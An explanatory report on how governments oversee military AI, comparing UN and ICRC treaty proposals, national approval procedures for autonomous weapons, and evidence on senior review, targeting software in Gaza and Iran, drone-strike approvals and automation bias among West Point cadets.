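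Reactions depended on what people had expected. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the decision a "significant step forward". The Associated Press reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, acknowledged the decision could be seen as a glass half full or half empty. The ICRC regretted that governments had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

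Løvold concluded that governments serious about a treaty would have to pursue it elsewhere. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions succeeded this way in 1997 and 2008. Such a treaty could be much stricter because Russia and the United States could not veto it, but it would not bind them unless they joined.

### Examples A and B under these proposals

Example A falls within the UN definition, because its commander names a class of vehicle and the drone finds the individual targets. The ICRC's proposals would still allow it. The ICRC lists military radars as military objectives by nature, and people do not trigger the drone, although its warhead may kill the vehicle's crew. If engineers trained A to attack ordinary trucks that the enemy used for supplies, it would break the proposed restriction, and if they trained it to recognise soldiers, the proposals would make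 it illegal.

Under the measures in the December 2025 draft, a launch order for A might permit at most three strikes in two hours, inside a marked area of open country, and only on listed types of military radar. A person in the chain of command would have to assess whether the order was lawful. The drone would need a recall link or a means of disabling itself, and it could not widen its own search. If engineers added a new radar to its library and this significantly affected how A identified targets, lawyers would have to review the change.

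None of this would require anyone to approve individual strikes. Human Rights Watch's proposed ban on weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control might be stricter, depending on whether a tight launch order counts as enough control. The draft also would not require a minister to approve A, although a minister could use the draft as a checklist before fielding a drone, and refuse one that could not keep to a tight launch order.

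The definition based on capability could also affect drones that senior officials do not currently review. The American exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how forces intend to use them. Under In den Bosch's interpretation, a drone that can complete a mission alone has the relevant capability even if its operators usually choose each target. The exception for chosen targets might still cover the flights in which they do.

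Example B, the software that ranks targets for an officer, is mostly outside these proposals because the officer intervenes before any weapon fires. The definition could cover it if it sent its list straight to the weapons. In the EJIL: Talk! article, Aurel Sari points out that sensors and analytical software might count as parts of an autonomous weapon merely because they can supply one with data. States might then have to conduct legal reviews of software like B, and Sari doubts that negotiators clearly intended this.

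For B in its ordinary form, existing law matters more than the draft treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) argues that a military that deliberately shortens the time for checking targets cannot use haste to excuse a failure to take precautions. On this view, B's officers need enough time and independent information to reject a recommendation, and commanders must slow the software down if the officers lack either. Austria also asks for safeguards on how people and decision-support systems work together, but has not proposed binding rules for them.

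An earlier version of the UN text came closer to covering B. In 2024 the draft description of autonomous weapons included those that need only "nominal human input" after activation. Article 36 supported this addition as a way to close loopholes. It might have applied to a weapon that fired whenever a tired officer clicked through B's list. The December 2025 draft did not include this wording.

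## Why governments prefer different arrangements

Governments that accept the same law of war still disagree about who should approve a weapon like example A, the drone that hunts radar vehicles without further approval. Afina, who attended five regional meetings on military AI in 2025, attributes the differences to security conditions, legal traditions, perceptions of threat and technological maturity. Other possible causes are how an army commands its troops, the needs of allies and the fear of accepting limits that a rival will ignore.

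The evidence for all of these explanations is thin. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which ran the meetings, did not conduct a statistical survey, so its results show the range of views but not how common each one is. Most governments also publish too little about their approvals for a systematic comparison. The known cases can still count against an explanation they contradict. An explanation may also fit one choice but not another, because a government decides separately who approves a weapon, how much to leave to commanders or software during an attack, and which international texts to sign.

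### Threat and speed

A state that expects fast attacks or jammed communications should delegate more, because an order from the capital may arrive too late. Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in *Command and Control in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (1992). Leaders with little time to respond tend to pass authority down to their officers, while leaders who distrust their officers tend to keep it.

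This explains differences between weapons quite well. The American exemption for defending bases and ships against massed attacks follows the same logic.

The threat a country faces explains differences between countries less well. South Korea's capital is within range of North Korean artillery, yet a committee at the top of its defence ministry decides on military AI. Australia faces no comparable threat, but its policy doesn't reserve any decision for a minister.

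A general can delegate a decision to a captain, who can delegate it to software. A government could accept that a slow headquarters is a reason to trust the captain, but reject the argument that a jammed link between the captain and the drone is a reason to trust the software.

The threats governments face seem to affect which risks they worry about. At the UNIDIR meetings, African states focused on armed groups acquiring AI, while several states in West Asia and the Middle East were most concerned about its effect on nuclear stability. Some Latin American participants described armed forces that mainly do non-combat work, such as building airports, and noted that their region has no wars between states. Who may launch example A is probably not an urgent question for these governments.

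### Ukraine as a test

Ukraine should fit the threat explanation well, because it faces a larger army and heavy jamming. Danylo Tsvok, the head of the defence ministry's AI centre, told the Associated Press (2026): "We need to be faster than the enemy in decision-making." The armed forces already use AI to fly drones at targets and help plan operations, according to Reuters' *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026).

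Much of Ukraine's policy fits the prediction. Its white paper on regulating AI leaves out defence on the grounds that restrictions would put the country at a disadvantage against the aggressor, according to the International Bar Association's *Regulation of artificial intelligence*. A draft of the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Strategy for the development of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine* sets targets of less than 12 weeks by 2028 and less than eight by 2030 for the time between confirming a military need and fielding a solution. The draft also warns that too much concern with avoiding risk could limit the benefits of AI.

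Ukraine has also loosened its rules for drones in general. Many peacetime requirements do not apply during martial law or for three months afterwards, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence simplifies regulations for using UAVs*. Interfax-Ukraine reports that unit commanders can now issue their own orders authorising people to operate drones. These changes are not specific to AI, but they are the kind of delegation that the threat explanation predicts.

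Ukrainian guidance on autonomous weapons is much more cautious. Two lawyers from the command of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces helped write *Guidelines & Key Issues in compliance with international humanitarian law* (2026), published by Geneva Call, a humanitarian organisation that trains fighters in the law of war. The guidelines call for meaningful human control over the choice of target and the moment of attack. They would keep autonomous systems out of densely populated areas except for imperative military necessity, and they recommend a legal review before combat use.

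The advice on jamming is the hardest to reconcile with the threat explanation. Under that advice, an autonomous system that loses communication or control should automatically return to base, shut down or neutralise itself. A drone that did this whenever Russia jammed its link would lose one of the main military advantages of autonomy.

The guidelines also include a checklist, and forces may not launch until they have confirmed every point or obtained "a superior commander's authorisation". One point is that the operator keeps the final decision on each attack. Nobody approves A's individual attacks, so A cannot meet this point and, read literally, the checklist would require a superior commander's authorisation for every flight. The checklist does not specify that commander's rank or involve a minister. It allows authority to move down the chain of command, but a person must still take responsibility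 for the exception.

The guidelines are only recommendations, and there is no public record of how often units follow them, but Ukrainian officials give the same message elsewhere. In its reply to the UN Secretary-General, Ukraine warned that excessive reliance on AI could make people lose control of critical military processes, and that hasty use of weapons with poor target recognition could kill more civilians. The defence ministry's AI centre, which opened in March 2026, describes its approach as keeping a human "in the loop", according to LB.ua's *Питання не в тому як досягти 100 автономності* (2026).

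Threat therefore explains the shorter route to the front and the greater freedom of unit commanders, but not the restrictive guidelines or why Ukraine endorsed the 2023 declaration and the REAIM texts while Russia, its enemy, rejected them.

### What allies want

Ukraine's dependence on its partners may explain part of this. In the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Delivery of humanitarian aid by drone and evacuation of civilians*, Inna Zavorotko, a ministry lawyer, described a report on compliance with the law of war as a way to show partners that Ukraine is reliable. According to the Ukrainian Red Cross, she said that a reputation for keeping agreements is crucial for receiving military assistance. Swissinfo's *How Ukraine’s army is learning to protect civilians* connects the government's interest in this law to its hopes of joining the European Union and NATO. None of these statements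 is about AI, but many of the countries that arm Ukraine endorsed the 2023 declaration.

Allies can also push a government to adopt military AI faster. The Japanese official who warned about cooperation with the United States was worried that Japan's forces would adopt AI too slowly. A small ally may therefore feel pressure to make more cautious public commitments while buying AI more quickly.

Alliances explain which international texts a government signs better than they explain its procedures for overseeing military AI. Britain and the United States are close allies, yet Britain grades risks while the United States reviews certain types of weapon. Allies do not always sign the same texts either. Britain, Canada, France and Germany signed the 2026 REAIM text, but the United States did not. *The EU and Military AI Governance* (Creutz, Javadi and colleagues, 2024) describes NATO as able to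 put principles into practice through common standards and planning. A common standard could settle how allies test a drone, but each country would still decide who approves it.

### Command culture and constitutional duties

Many Western armies teach "mission command", in which a commander sets the aim and lets subordinates choose how to achieve it. Other armies centralise command. Caitlin Talmadge argues in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) that leaders who fear a coup often concentrate command and restrict training, even though this makes their forces fight worse. Armies that teach mission command would probably trust commanders with AI, while centralised armies would probably keep approval at the top.

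Pete Hegseth's wish to move decisions closer to frontline units fits this expectation. Approval by China's Central Military Commission would fit it too, if China uses that arrangement. But the American and British forces both teach mission command and still refer some systems to very senior officials. Russia is usually considered centralised, yet it puts responsibility on the official who orders a weapon's use, and that official may be fairly junior.

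Command culture mainly concerns how troops fight, so an army can give a captain great freedom in battle and still let only a few people decide which weapons the captain receives. It is also unclear what a distrustful leader would think of A. The leader might refuse to let a distant unit launch it, or might prefer software to an officer who could disobey.

Governments may also differ because of their constitutions. A minister who must answer to parliament for a disaster has a reason to want the final say on a dangerous weapon. Germany fits this explanation fairly well. Its constitution gives the defence minister command of the armed forces in peacetime, and in 2022, after years of dispute, a parliamentary committee had to approve the purchase of missiles for the Heron TP drone. However, the committee had this power because it controlled the budget, regardless of how autonomous the drone was.

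Britain fits less well, because its ministers approve even the riskiest AI only "by exception". Australia has a similar tradition of ministers answering to parliament, but it relies on an Accountable Officer for each stage instead of Britain's grades. Duties to parliament may determine who has to explain a failure, but they leave a ministry considerable freedom over who approves the AI beforehand.

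### The change in American policy

Fixed national traits cannot by themselves explain the change in US policy between 2023 and 2026. The United States promoted the 2023 declaration, but it later declined to sign the 2026 REAIM text and repealed its 2024 safeguards for software like example B, which ranks targets for an officer. Over the same period, its constitution stayed the same, its command culture changed little, and its military AI programme remained one of the world's largest.

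The arrival of an administration that distrusted extra reviews is a more obvious explanation for the policy change than a growing threat. The war in Ukraine showed how quickly drones have to adapt, which could explain some of the change, but the war was already in its third year when the Biden administration issued the 2024 safeguards. The two administrations could draw different conclusions about the value of approval from the same war.

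Older institutions still mattered. The senior review of autonomous weapons has survived three changes of president since 2012, and in 2026 a Senate committee with a Republican majority voted to write it into law. Fixed traits may help explain why an established procedure survives, even if they do not explain why a president adds or removes newer ones. Comparisons of national positions should therefore give dates, because the American positions of 2023 and 2026 differ on some points as much as those of two different countries.

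### Buyers and developers

Most states at the UNIDIR meetings expected to buy military AI from abroad, not develop it. A state that buys three systems has less to review than one that develops hundreds, and may not need a permanent working group. It also cannot apply the first American approval, which comes before development, because a foreign company has finished the design before the buyer sees it. The nearest equivalent is the contract, in which the buyer can demand test results or the right to inspect training data.

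Afina describes an exercise at the meetings that showed which safeguards people would demand. Participants played officials in an escalating conflict who had two months to buy three AI systems: electronic warfare equipment, a swarm of surveillance vehicles and decision-support software much like B. The deadline was realistic, since Ukraine wants to field new solutions in less than eight weeks. For each system, every participant voted for three of ten possible safeguards.

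Participants chose different safeguards for different systems. They emphasised controlling maintenance of the electronic warfare equipment, and favoured reliability and regular performance reviews for the swarm. For the decision-support software, they favoured repeated legal reviews and information about how its makers had trained and tested it. This suggests that people under the same time pressure still want closer legal scrutiny of software that influences decisions to use force.

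Preferences also differed by region. Participants from West Asia and the Middle East strongly favoured taking over maintenance and gave almost no votes to independent outside reviews. Participants from Europe and North America were more open to outside reviews and cared little about a complete handover. Some participants linked the West Asian and Middle Eastern preferences to the large share of research that government agencies conduct there. Afina cautions that the votes do not represent regional positions. The ten safeguards did not include approval by a senior official, so the exercise does not show how much participants would have valued it.

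Some apparent policy preferences may reflect a lack of staff. Many participants who wanted to take over maintenance admitted that they did not have the people to do it. A minister in such a country can insist on seeing a test report but may have nobody able to find its weaknesses. Some governments reported that no ministry was clearly responsible for military AI, and others said that the lack of a national policy kept them from endorsing a REAIM text.

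Capacity explains much less about why the largest developers differ. The United States, China and Russia all have the staff to draw up a list of approving officials, but only the United States publishes one.

### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, called the choice facing governments at the 2026 REAIM summit a "prisoner's dilemma". In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but if both refuse, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

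Suppose two rivals each decide whether to put their drones through a demanding senior review. A state that skips it gains *g* if its rival does not, and a state that conducts it loses *l* if its rival skips. Any state that skips also pays a cost *c* in accidents, attacks on its own troops and trouble with allies. If both skip, neither gets ahead and both pay *c*. With invented values of 5 for *g*, 5 for *l* and 2 for *c*, one state's results are:

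| | Rival conducts the review | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| This state conducts the review | 0 | −5 |
| This state skips it | 3 | −2 |

Each state does better by skipping, whatever its rival does, but both would prefer the 0 they get if neither skips to the −2 they get if both do. In this model, the rivals face a prisoner's dilemma whenever *g* and *l* are both larger than *c*.

If *c* rises to 6, conducting the review is better in both columns, so there is no dilemma. If *c* is 2 and *l* is 5 but *g* is only 1, each state does best by copying its rival. This is called a stag hunt, and Robert Jervis used it in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) to show how states that prefer restraint may abandon it out of fear. Reliable information about the rival could solve a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state would be tempted to cheat even with that information, so cooperation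 needs penalties or the prospect of future dealings.

The right model depends on the limit. Senior review delays a weapon, but it may also catch faults that would endanger the state's own troops, so *c* could be large. If A must always keep a recall link, however, an enemy could jam the link and make the drone useless while the enemy's own drones kept attacking. Brekelmans's description is more convincing for limits like this than for senior approval.

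Governments have also accepted limits without waiting for their rivals. The United States adopted its senior review in 2012 without a matching promise from Russia or China, and Ukraine endorsed texts that Russia rejects. Either these commitments had few drawbacks or the governments expected to benefit from them anyway. Brekelmans seemed to see such benefits. In the Reuters report carried by Dawn, the minister said that the speed of Russia and China made it more urgent both to develop AI and to work on its responsible use, and that the two "go hand-in-hand".

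Some signatures were also missing for reasons other than fear of rivals. Some Latin American governments objected to the earlier REAIM texts because they wanted more emphasis on preventing risks, or because they thought a reference to nuclear weapons might legitimise such weapons. A few governments first saw the Seoul blueprint at the summit, and some needed several ministries to clear a text before they could endorse it.

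### Values, facts and wording

Some disagreements are about values and would remain even if every government had the same information. At the UNIDIR meetings, several governments, particularly from Latin America and the Caribbean, argued that making forces more lethal is incompatible with "responsible" AI. Others considered it responsible to develop military AI, within the law, because of the way states now fight.

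Other disputes concern facts. Some participants doubted that human involvement always improves military action, and some questioned the assumption that regulation slows innovation. The Trump administration's complaint about bureaucracy is also partly factual, because someone could measure how many weeks a review adds and how many faults it finds.

Sometimes governments merely use words differently. Participants noted that lawyers, engineers and policymakers mean different things by "the human element", and asked whether pressing a button should count. Two governments may both demand "human control" but have quite different arrangements in mind, or they may reject each other's phrase while following much the same procedure.

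A specific case can help separate these disagreements, such as whether a commander may send a drone over open country for two hours to attack military radars. If two governments would allow this under the same conditions, their dispute about "control" was mostly about wording. If one refuses because it expects the drone to mistake farm vehicles for radars, they disagree about a fact that tests could help settle. If it would refuse even a drone that never made a mistake, they disagree about values.

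## What approval at the top has achieved in practice

Governments that disagree about senior approval are partly disagreeing about facts. Supporters of a fixed review expect it to stop bad weapons, while supporters of control over each attack expect such a review to miss the decisions that kill people. Governments that rely on commanders expect trained people to judge a machine's advice well. Some evidence exists on each point, but the clearest comes from students and from drone strikes that involved little AI.

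### How often officials have used the senior review

No weapon seems to have gone through the American senior review of autonomous weapons in its first decade. In March 2019, more than six years after the Pentagon created the review, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". That year the Congressional Research Service also knew of no weapon that had gone through it, according to Human Rights Watch, and explained that the United States was not known to be developing such weapons. In 2022 Michael Horowitz, then in charge of the policy, confirmed that no part of the Pentagon had yet triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*.

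Breaking Defense later pointed out that the 2019 statement could be true either because no proposed weapon had the features that trigger the review or because the Pentagon had waived the review for any that did. A weapon with a waiver was not "required" to undergo the review, so a count of zero does not prove that there were no autonomous weapons.

Officials disclosed even less after the Pentagon rewrote the directive in January 2023. In August, though, a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy told DefenseScoop that the new process had started and that the details were classified. This is the clearest public sign that a weapon has entered the review, but it does not show that any weapon has completed it.

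In January 2025, the Congressional Research Service still said the United States was not known to have lethal autonomous weapons. In the March 2026 edition of its report, it dropped that wording and said only that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the country was developing or had developed them. The change may reflect new weapons or just more cautious drafting.

Congress should know more than the public, because the law reproduced in AGORA requires the Pentagon to report to it every lethal autonomous weapon that senior officials have approved or exempted by waiver, with dates. According to DefenseScoop (2024), the yearly report must also list weapons that are still under review or that officials did not approve, and it must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex. The first report was due on 31 December 2025. No copy seems to be publicly available, so outsiders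 still have no count of approvals, refusals or waivers.

### Why a review might have nothing to do

The review may have prevented some weapons even if it has never been used. A service might drop its plan for a weapon like example A, the drone that hunts radar vehicles without further approval, because it expects the three officials to refuse, and no review file would then exist.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) gives some support to this explanation. Before the 2023 rewrite of the directive, many people inside the Pentagon believed that it prohibited autonomous weapons, and Horowitz thinks that fear of bureaucracy was still holding such weapons back in 2025. But this is a poor kind of deterrence, because a service that wrongly believes all autonomous weapons are banned will give up a safe design as readily as a reckless one.

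Horowitz also describes the review as a simple checklist of things any weapon should be able to show, and says it isn't an undue burden, whereas Gregory Allen called it "incredibly rigorous" in the CSIS commentary. Allen was describing the older version, and the newer one asks for more evidence, so the rewrite can't explain the difference. Horowitz's office led the rewrite and he wants the services to use the process, so he may understate the burden. Both descriptions could still be accurate if the criteria are familiar but it is hard to get three senior officials to agree on them.

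A service may also arrange a project so that the review never applies to it. Human Rights Watch mentions a complaint that the first armed drones did not get proper review because forces had first used them unarmed, for surveillance. Drones like the Altius, which Just Security described, can also go without review if operators are meant to choose every target. If a service keeps a person choosing each target to avoid the review, the review has arguably still achieved something, provided units in the field do not switch to the autonomous mode.

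The simplest explanation is that the rules cover few weapons. The provision for defending ships, for example, exempts the Phalanx, an automatic gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 and recently used against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. Horowitz points to its long safety record as evidence that ordinary checks are enough for such weapons.

The Patriot air-defence system has a worse record. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later found that the system was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. These are some of the best-documented failures of automation in American weapons, but a supervised Patriot defending troops or a base from incoming missiles would probably be exempt from senior review today.

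The technology was also immature for much of this period, which may be enough to explain the lack of reviews before 2022. Even if the Pentagon published its yearly reports to Congress, they could not fully settle the matter, because they do not have to list designs that a service abandoned or weapons it judged exempt. Nobody has publicly identified a weapon that the review stopped or improved.

### Who approved targets in Gaza

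The most closely reported use of software like example B, which ranks targets for an officer to approve, is by Israel in its war in Gaza. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two Israeli systems, Gospel and Lavender, that generated targeting recommendations and searched large databases of suspected combatants.

The most serious allegations came from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine in April 2024. By their account, the Lavender software marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and its users knew it was wrong about one time in ten. If both figures were right, it wrongly marked about 3,700 people, though forces did not attack everyone on the list. The interviewees also said officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target, mostly to check that the target was a man.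 The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, think the claim that approvals took only seconds was probably wrong. They read Israel's use of Lavender as reflecting how much confidence its commanders required before a strike. The 20-second figure is therefore disputed and not established for the whole campaign.

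More is known about the rank required to approve strikes. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that, within hours of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israel's military leadership gave mid-ranking officers authority to approve strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians each. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, the rules had rarely let officers risk killing ten or more. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces had followed the law.

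Reviewing Lavender before it entered service would not have settled how many civilians an officer could put at risk, because the leadership changed that limit after the war began. This supports the view that approving a system may not cover the decisions that matter most. But the case also counts against expecting more caution from higher ranks, because the order that loosened the limits came from the top, and against relying on a person to approve each attack, because officers approved these strikes. Public data do not separate deaths that resulted from bad recommendations from deaths that the rules allowed, so nobody can say how many a better review of the software would have prevented.

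### Speed and old data in the Iran war

American forces used similar software on a large scale in the 2026 war against Iran. The Maven Smart System combines surveillance from many sources and helps identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that before the war, an Army corps with about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the Iran war, the software reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it had once taken.

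That account suggests that senior commanders approved at least some of the targets. It does not give their ranks, the share of targets they approved or the time they spent on each. NOTUS reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. If one officer had approved them one at a time without a break, each would have received about 86 seconds. Several officers probably worked at once, and planners may have chosen many of the targets before the war. The average therefore shows the pressure on the system but not how long anyone looked at a target.

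In the first days of the war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that it had labelled a military facility. According to NOTUS, the data were reportedly out of date, but the outlet does not identify who approved the strike or establish whether AI recommended the target. A defense official told NOTUS that the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of any AI tool.

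If old data caused the mistake, a more senior approver would not necessarily have caught it, because a general who sees the label "military facility" has no more reason to doubt it than a captain does. A recent photograph might have helped, as might a rule that officers recheck any target whose record has passed a certain age. The school strike is therefore weak evidence for requiring more senior approval of individual targets, but it suggests that senior officials could usefully impose such a rule on all targets before the software enters service.

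In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to urgent defence. ARI argues that without a few seconds to think, an operator can become a rubber stamp. Five seconds would rule out the most mechanical approvals, but Abraham's sources described even 20 seconds as too short for a real check.

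### Drone strikes and the rank of the approver

The United States has repeatedly changed who approves drone strikes on suspected terrorists outside war zones, so these strikes are the closest thing to a test of whether the approver's rank matters. The table draws on partly redacted rules released by later administrations and on reporting by The New York Times and CBS News.

| Period | Who approved strikes | Rule on civilian harm |
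|---|---|---|
| By 2012 | Obama personally approved strikes in Yemen and Somalia, and the riskier ones in Pakistan | Not published at the time |
| 2013–2017 | Senior officials from several departments reviewed proposals, and the president decided disputed cases | "Near certainty" that no civilians would be hurt |
| 2017–2021 | The president approved a plan for each country, and commanders approved strikes under it | The same by default, but looser for adult men in some countries |
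| 2021–2025 | The White House reviewed proposed strikes, and from 2022 the president approved each person added to the target list | "Near certainty" |
| From 2025 | Commanders regained much of their freedom | Full rules not public |

Official figures from the Obama years seem to support senior approval. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence counted 473 strikes from January 2009 to the end of 2015, which killed between 64 and 116 civilians, or roughly 14 to 25 per 100 strikes. For 2016, when the stricter procedure was well established, it counted 53 strikes and one civilian death, or about two per 100.

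These figures cannot show that senior approval caused the fall. Obama had already approved many strikes personally before 2013, and the new rules also brought in reviewers from several departments and tightened the standard on civilian harm. The effects of these changes are impossible to separate. The first total also combines years before and after the change, and the strikes took place in different countries with different intelligence. Independent groups' estimates of the civilian toll for 2009 to 2015 range from about 200 to 900, all well above the official maximum of 116.

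The series then stops, because the Trump administration published no figure for 2017 and cancelled the requirement to do so in 2019. In Somalia, where commanders had gained more freedom, the military reported 35 strikes in 2017 and 63 in 2019. Amnesty International investigated five strikes there and concluded that they had killed 14 civilians, when the US military acknowledged no civilian deaths. Looser approval coincided with more strikes, but no reliable count shows whether each strike became more dangerous to civilians.

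Individual cases show mistakes at every level. In January 2015, after hundreds of hours of surveillance, an American strike near the Afghan-Pakistani border killed two Western hostages. In August 2021, military commanders under severe time pressure approved a strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. An Air Force investigation attributed the error to confirmation bias and poor communication. More time and more reviewers might have helped in Kabul, but they did not help in 2015, because nobody knew the hostages were there.

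Scale also limits the comparison. Cabinet-level officials could discuss 53 strikes in a year, but they could not have discussed 1,000 attacks in a day. Any lessons from the drone record about senior approval apply to rare, planned strikes on particular people. Governments can learn little from it about whether ministers could usefully approve the targets on B's list.

### How cadets responded to wrong advice

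Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental test of automation bias in a military population. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The members of the public were all 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten timed rounds of either seven or ten seconds each, with parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from what they believed was an AI system or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly made its advice right or wrong. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

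The study measured automation bias by counting how often people switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. It used only the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
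| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of all trials counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The percentages in the second row are low partly because the advice was correct in many of the trials. The third row is the better guide to what happens when the machine is wrong. In its statistical model, which adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it, cadets were less than half as likely as the public to accept a bad recommendation.

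The researchers call the rejection of correct advice "algorithm aversion", and found almost no difference between the groups. That result is harder to interpret. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and about 44% of rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 519 easier rounds with advice. The researchers counted 516, so their total seems to include rounds in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed, leaving no reason to switch. If so, the figure greatly exaggerates how often people rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

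The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). For the public the difference was negligible. An army would want the cadets' response, provided that the description of the testing is true.

Training may explain the cadets' better results, but the experiment did not test this. The academy selects its students, who may have been more careful to begin with. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. Identifying aircraft at a desk is also far simpler than judging whether a building is a command post during a war. The result is good evidence that automation bias varies between groups, but weaker evidence that military training can eliminate it.

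### Senior officers and ministers

The cadets were about 22 years old, so the experiment doesn't show how seniority affects performance. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating it with sergeants and with officers later in their careers, who might do better or worse. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, has surveyed officers at American war colleges about the kinds of military AI they would trust. Such surveys measure attitudes but don't test whether an officer spots a wrong recommendation.

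No published experiment appears to have tested how ministers or top defence officials respond to advice from military AI. In a study of 9,000 adults, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly, that automation bias appeared among people who knew a little, and that it levelled off among those who knew most. A minister who has had one briefing on AI could therefore be prone to automation bias. But ministers also have advisers, and may be more used than most people to questioning confident experts.

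In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. This is the best-known case of people wrongly distrusting an automated system, and the long experience of the Navy captain in command did not prevent it.

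Ministers would rarely face a choice like that one, and would normally see a file that others had prepared. A more relevant experiment would give them a realistic file on B with a serious flaw in the test results and record who noticed it. Senior leaders can also cause the problem themselves. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy justifies, the resulting mistakes come from the organisation's leaders, not the operator's bias.

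### Test results and the people who check them

Officials who decide from a file depend on whoever produced the evidence in it, so the three officials who sign in the American review will not find a fault that the tests missed.

Some weapons are much easier to test than others. Horowitz expects that developers could show that an autonomous weapon reliably recognises enemy ships or aircraft long before they could do so for individual people. An autonomous tank would be among the hardest to test because it could meet many situations and targets. A senior official can therefore rely more on good test results from open sea than on similar results from a town.

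The tests also have to measure the right thing. Human Rights Watch noticed that the 2023 directive changed its definition of an "unintended engagement", the kind of failure that testing should prevent. The old definition covered damage to people or objects that operators did not intend to target, while the new one covers the use of force against them. If a weapon hits the right radar vehicle but the blast destroys the house next to it, testers might not record a failure under the new wording. A Pentagon official told Human Rights Watch that the aim was to broaden the definition. Reviewers must also consider risks to non-targets separately, so the change need not hide such damage, but they would have to ask for the figures.

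Software that changes in service needs repeated testing, but the office that independently oversees such tests has been shrinking. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the director of operational test and evaluation to cut its staff from 94 to 46, arguing that much of its work duplicated what others did. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Testing would continue, because the armed services run most tests, but the Pentagon would have fewer people outside the services who can say that a test was too easy. Weak testing could mislead the troops as well as the officials who approve the weapon, since at least some military users seem to trust an AI system more when they hear that it is well tested.

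### How long a review takes

The main argument against senior review is that it takes time, but no one has published a figure for how many weeks it adds. The Pentagon has not disclosed when any weapon entered or left the process. Therefore, neither the critics who say it causes long delays nor Horowitz, who says the burden is light, can show that they are right.

There is better evidence of delay in other Pentagon approvals. On 2 October 2026 the department ordered faster decisions on weapons that shoot down or disable drones. According to *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), it wanted to grant authority to operate a tested system in days or weeks instead of months. The order also dealt with radio frequencies and repeated safety reviews. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth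 issued a corrected copy in November, so some details may have changed.

Many of these weapons defend bases against drones and would be exempt from senior review. Their delays came from routine approvals lower down, so abolishing senior review would not have shortened them. A service that complains about slow approval may be blaming senior review for real delays that it did not cause.

Parts of the October order would also suit the senior review. Officials may give interim or conditional approval when tests show that the risk is low or manageable, which is safer than waiving a review. They must give written reasons for a refusal, and if they do nothing for 30 days, the unit that made the request notifies the defense secretary's office. The order also directs them to treat delay as an operational risk, which is reasonable if they give the same weight to the risk of fielding a weapon that attacks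 the wrong target. If the Pentagon also recorded dates and reasons for the senior review, Congress could compare how many weeks the review added with the faults it found.
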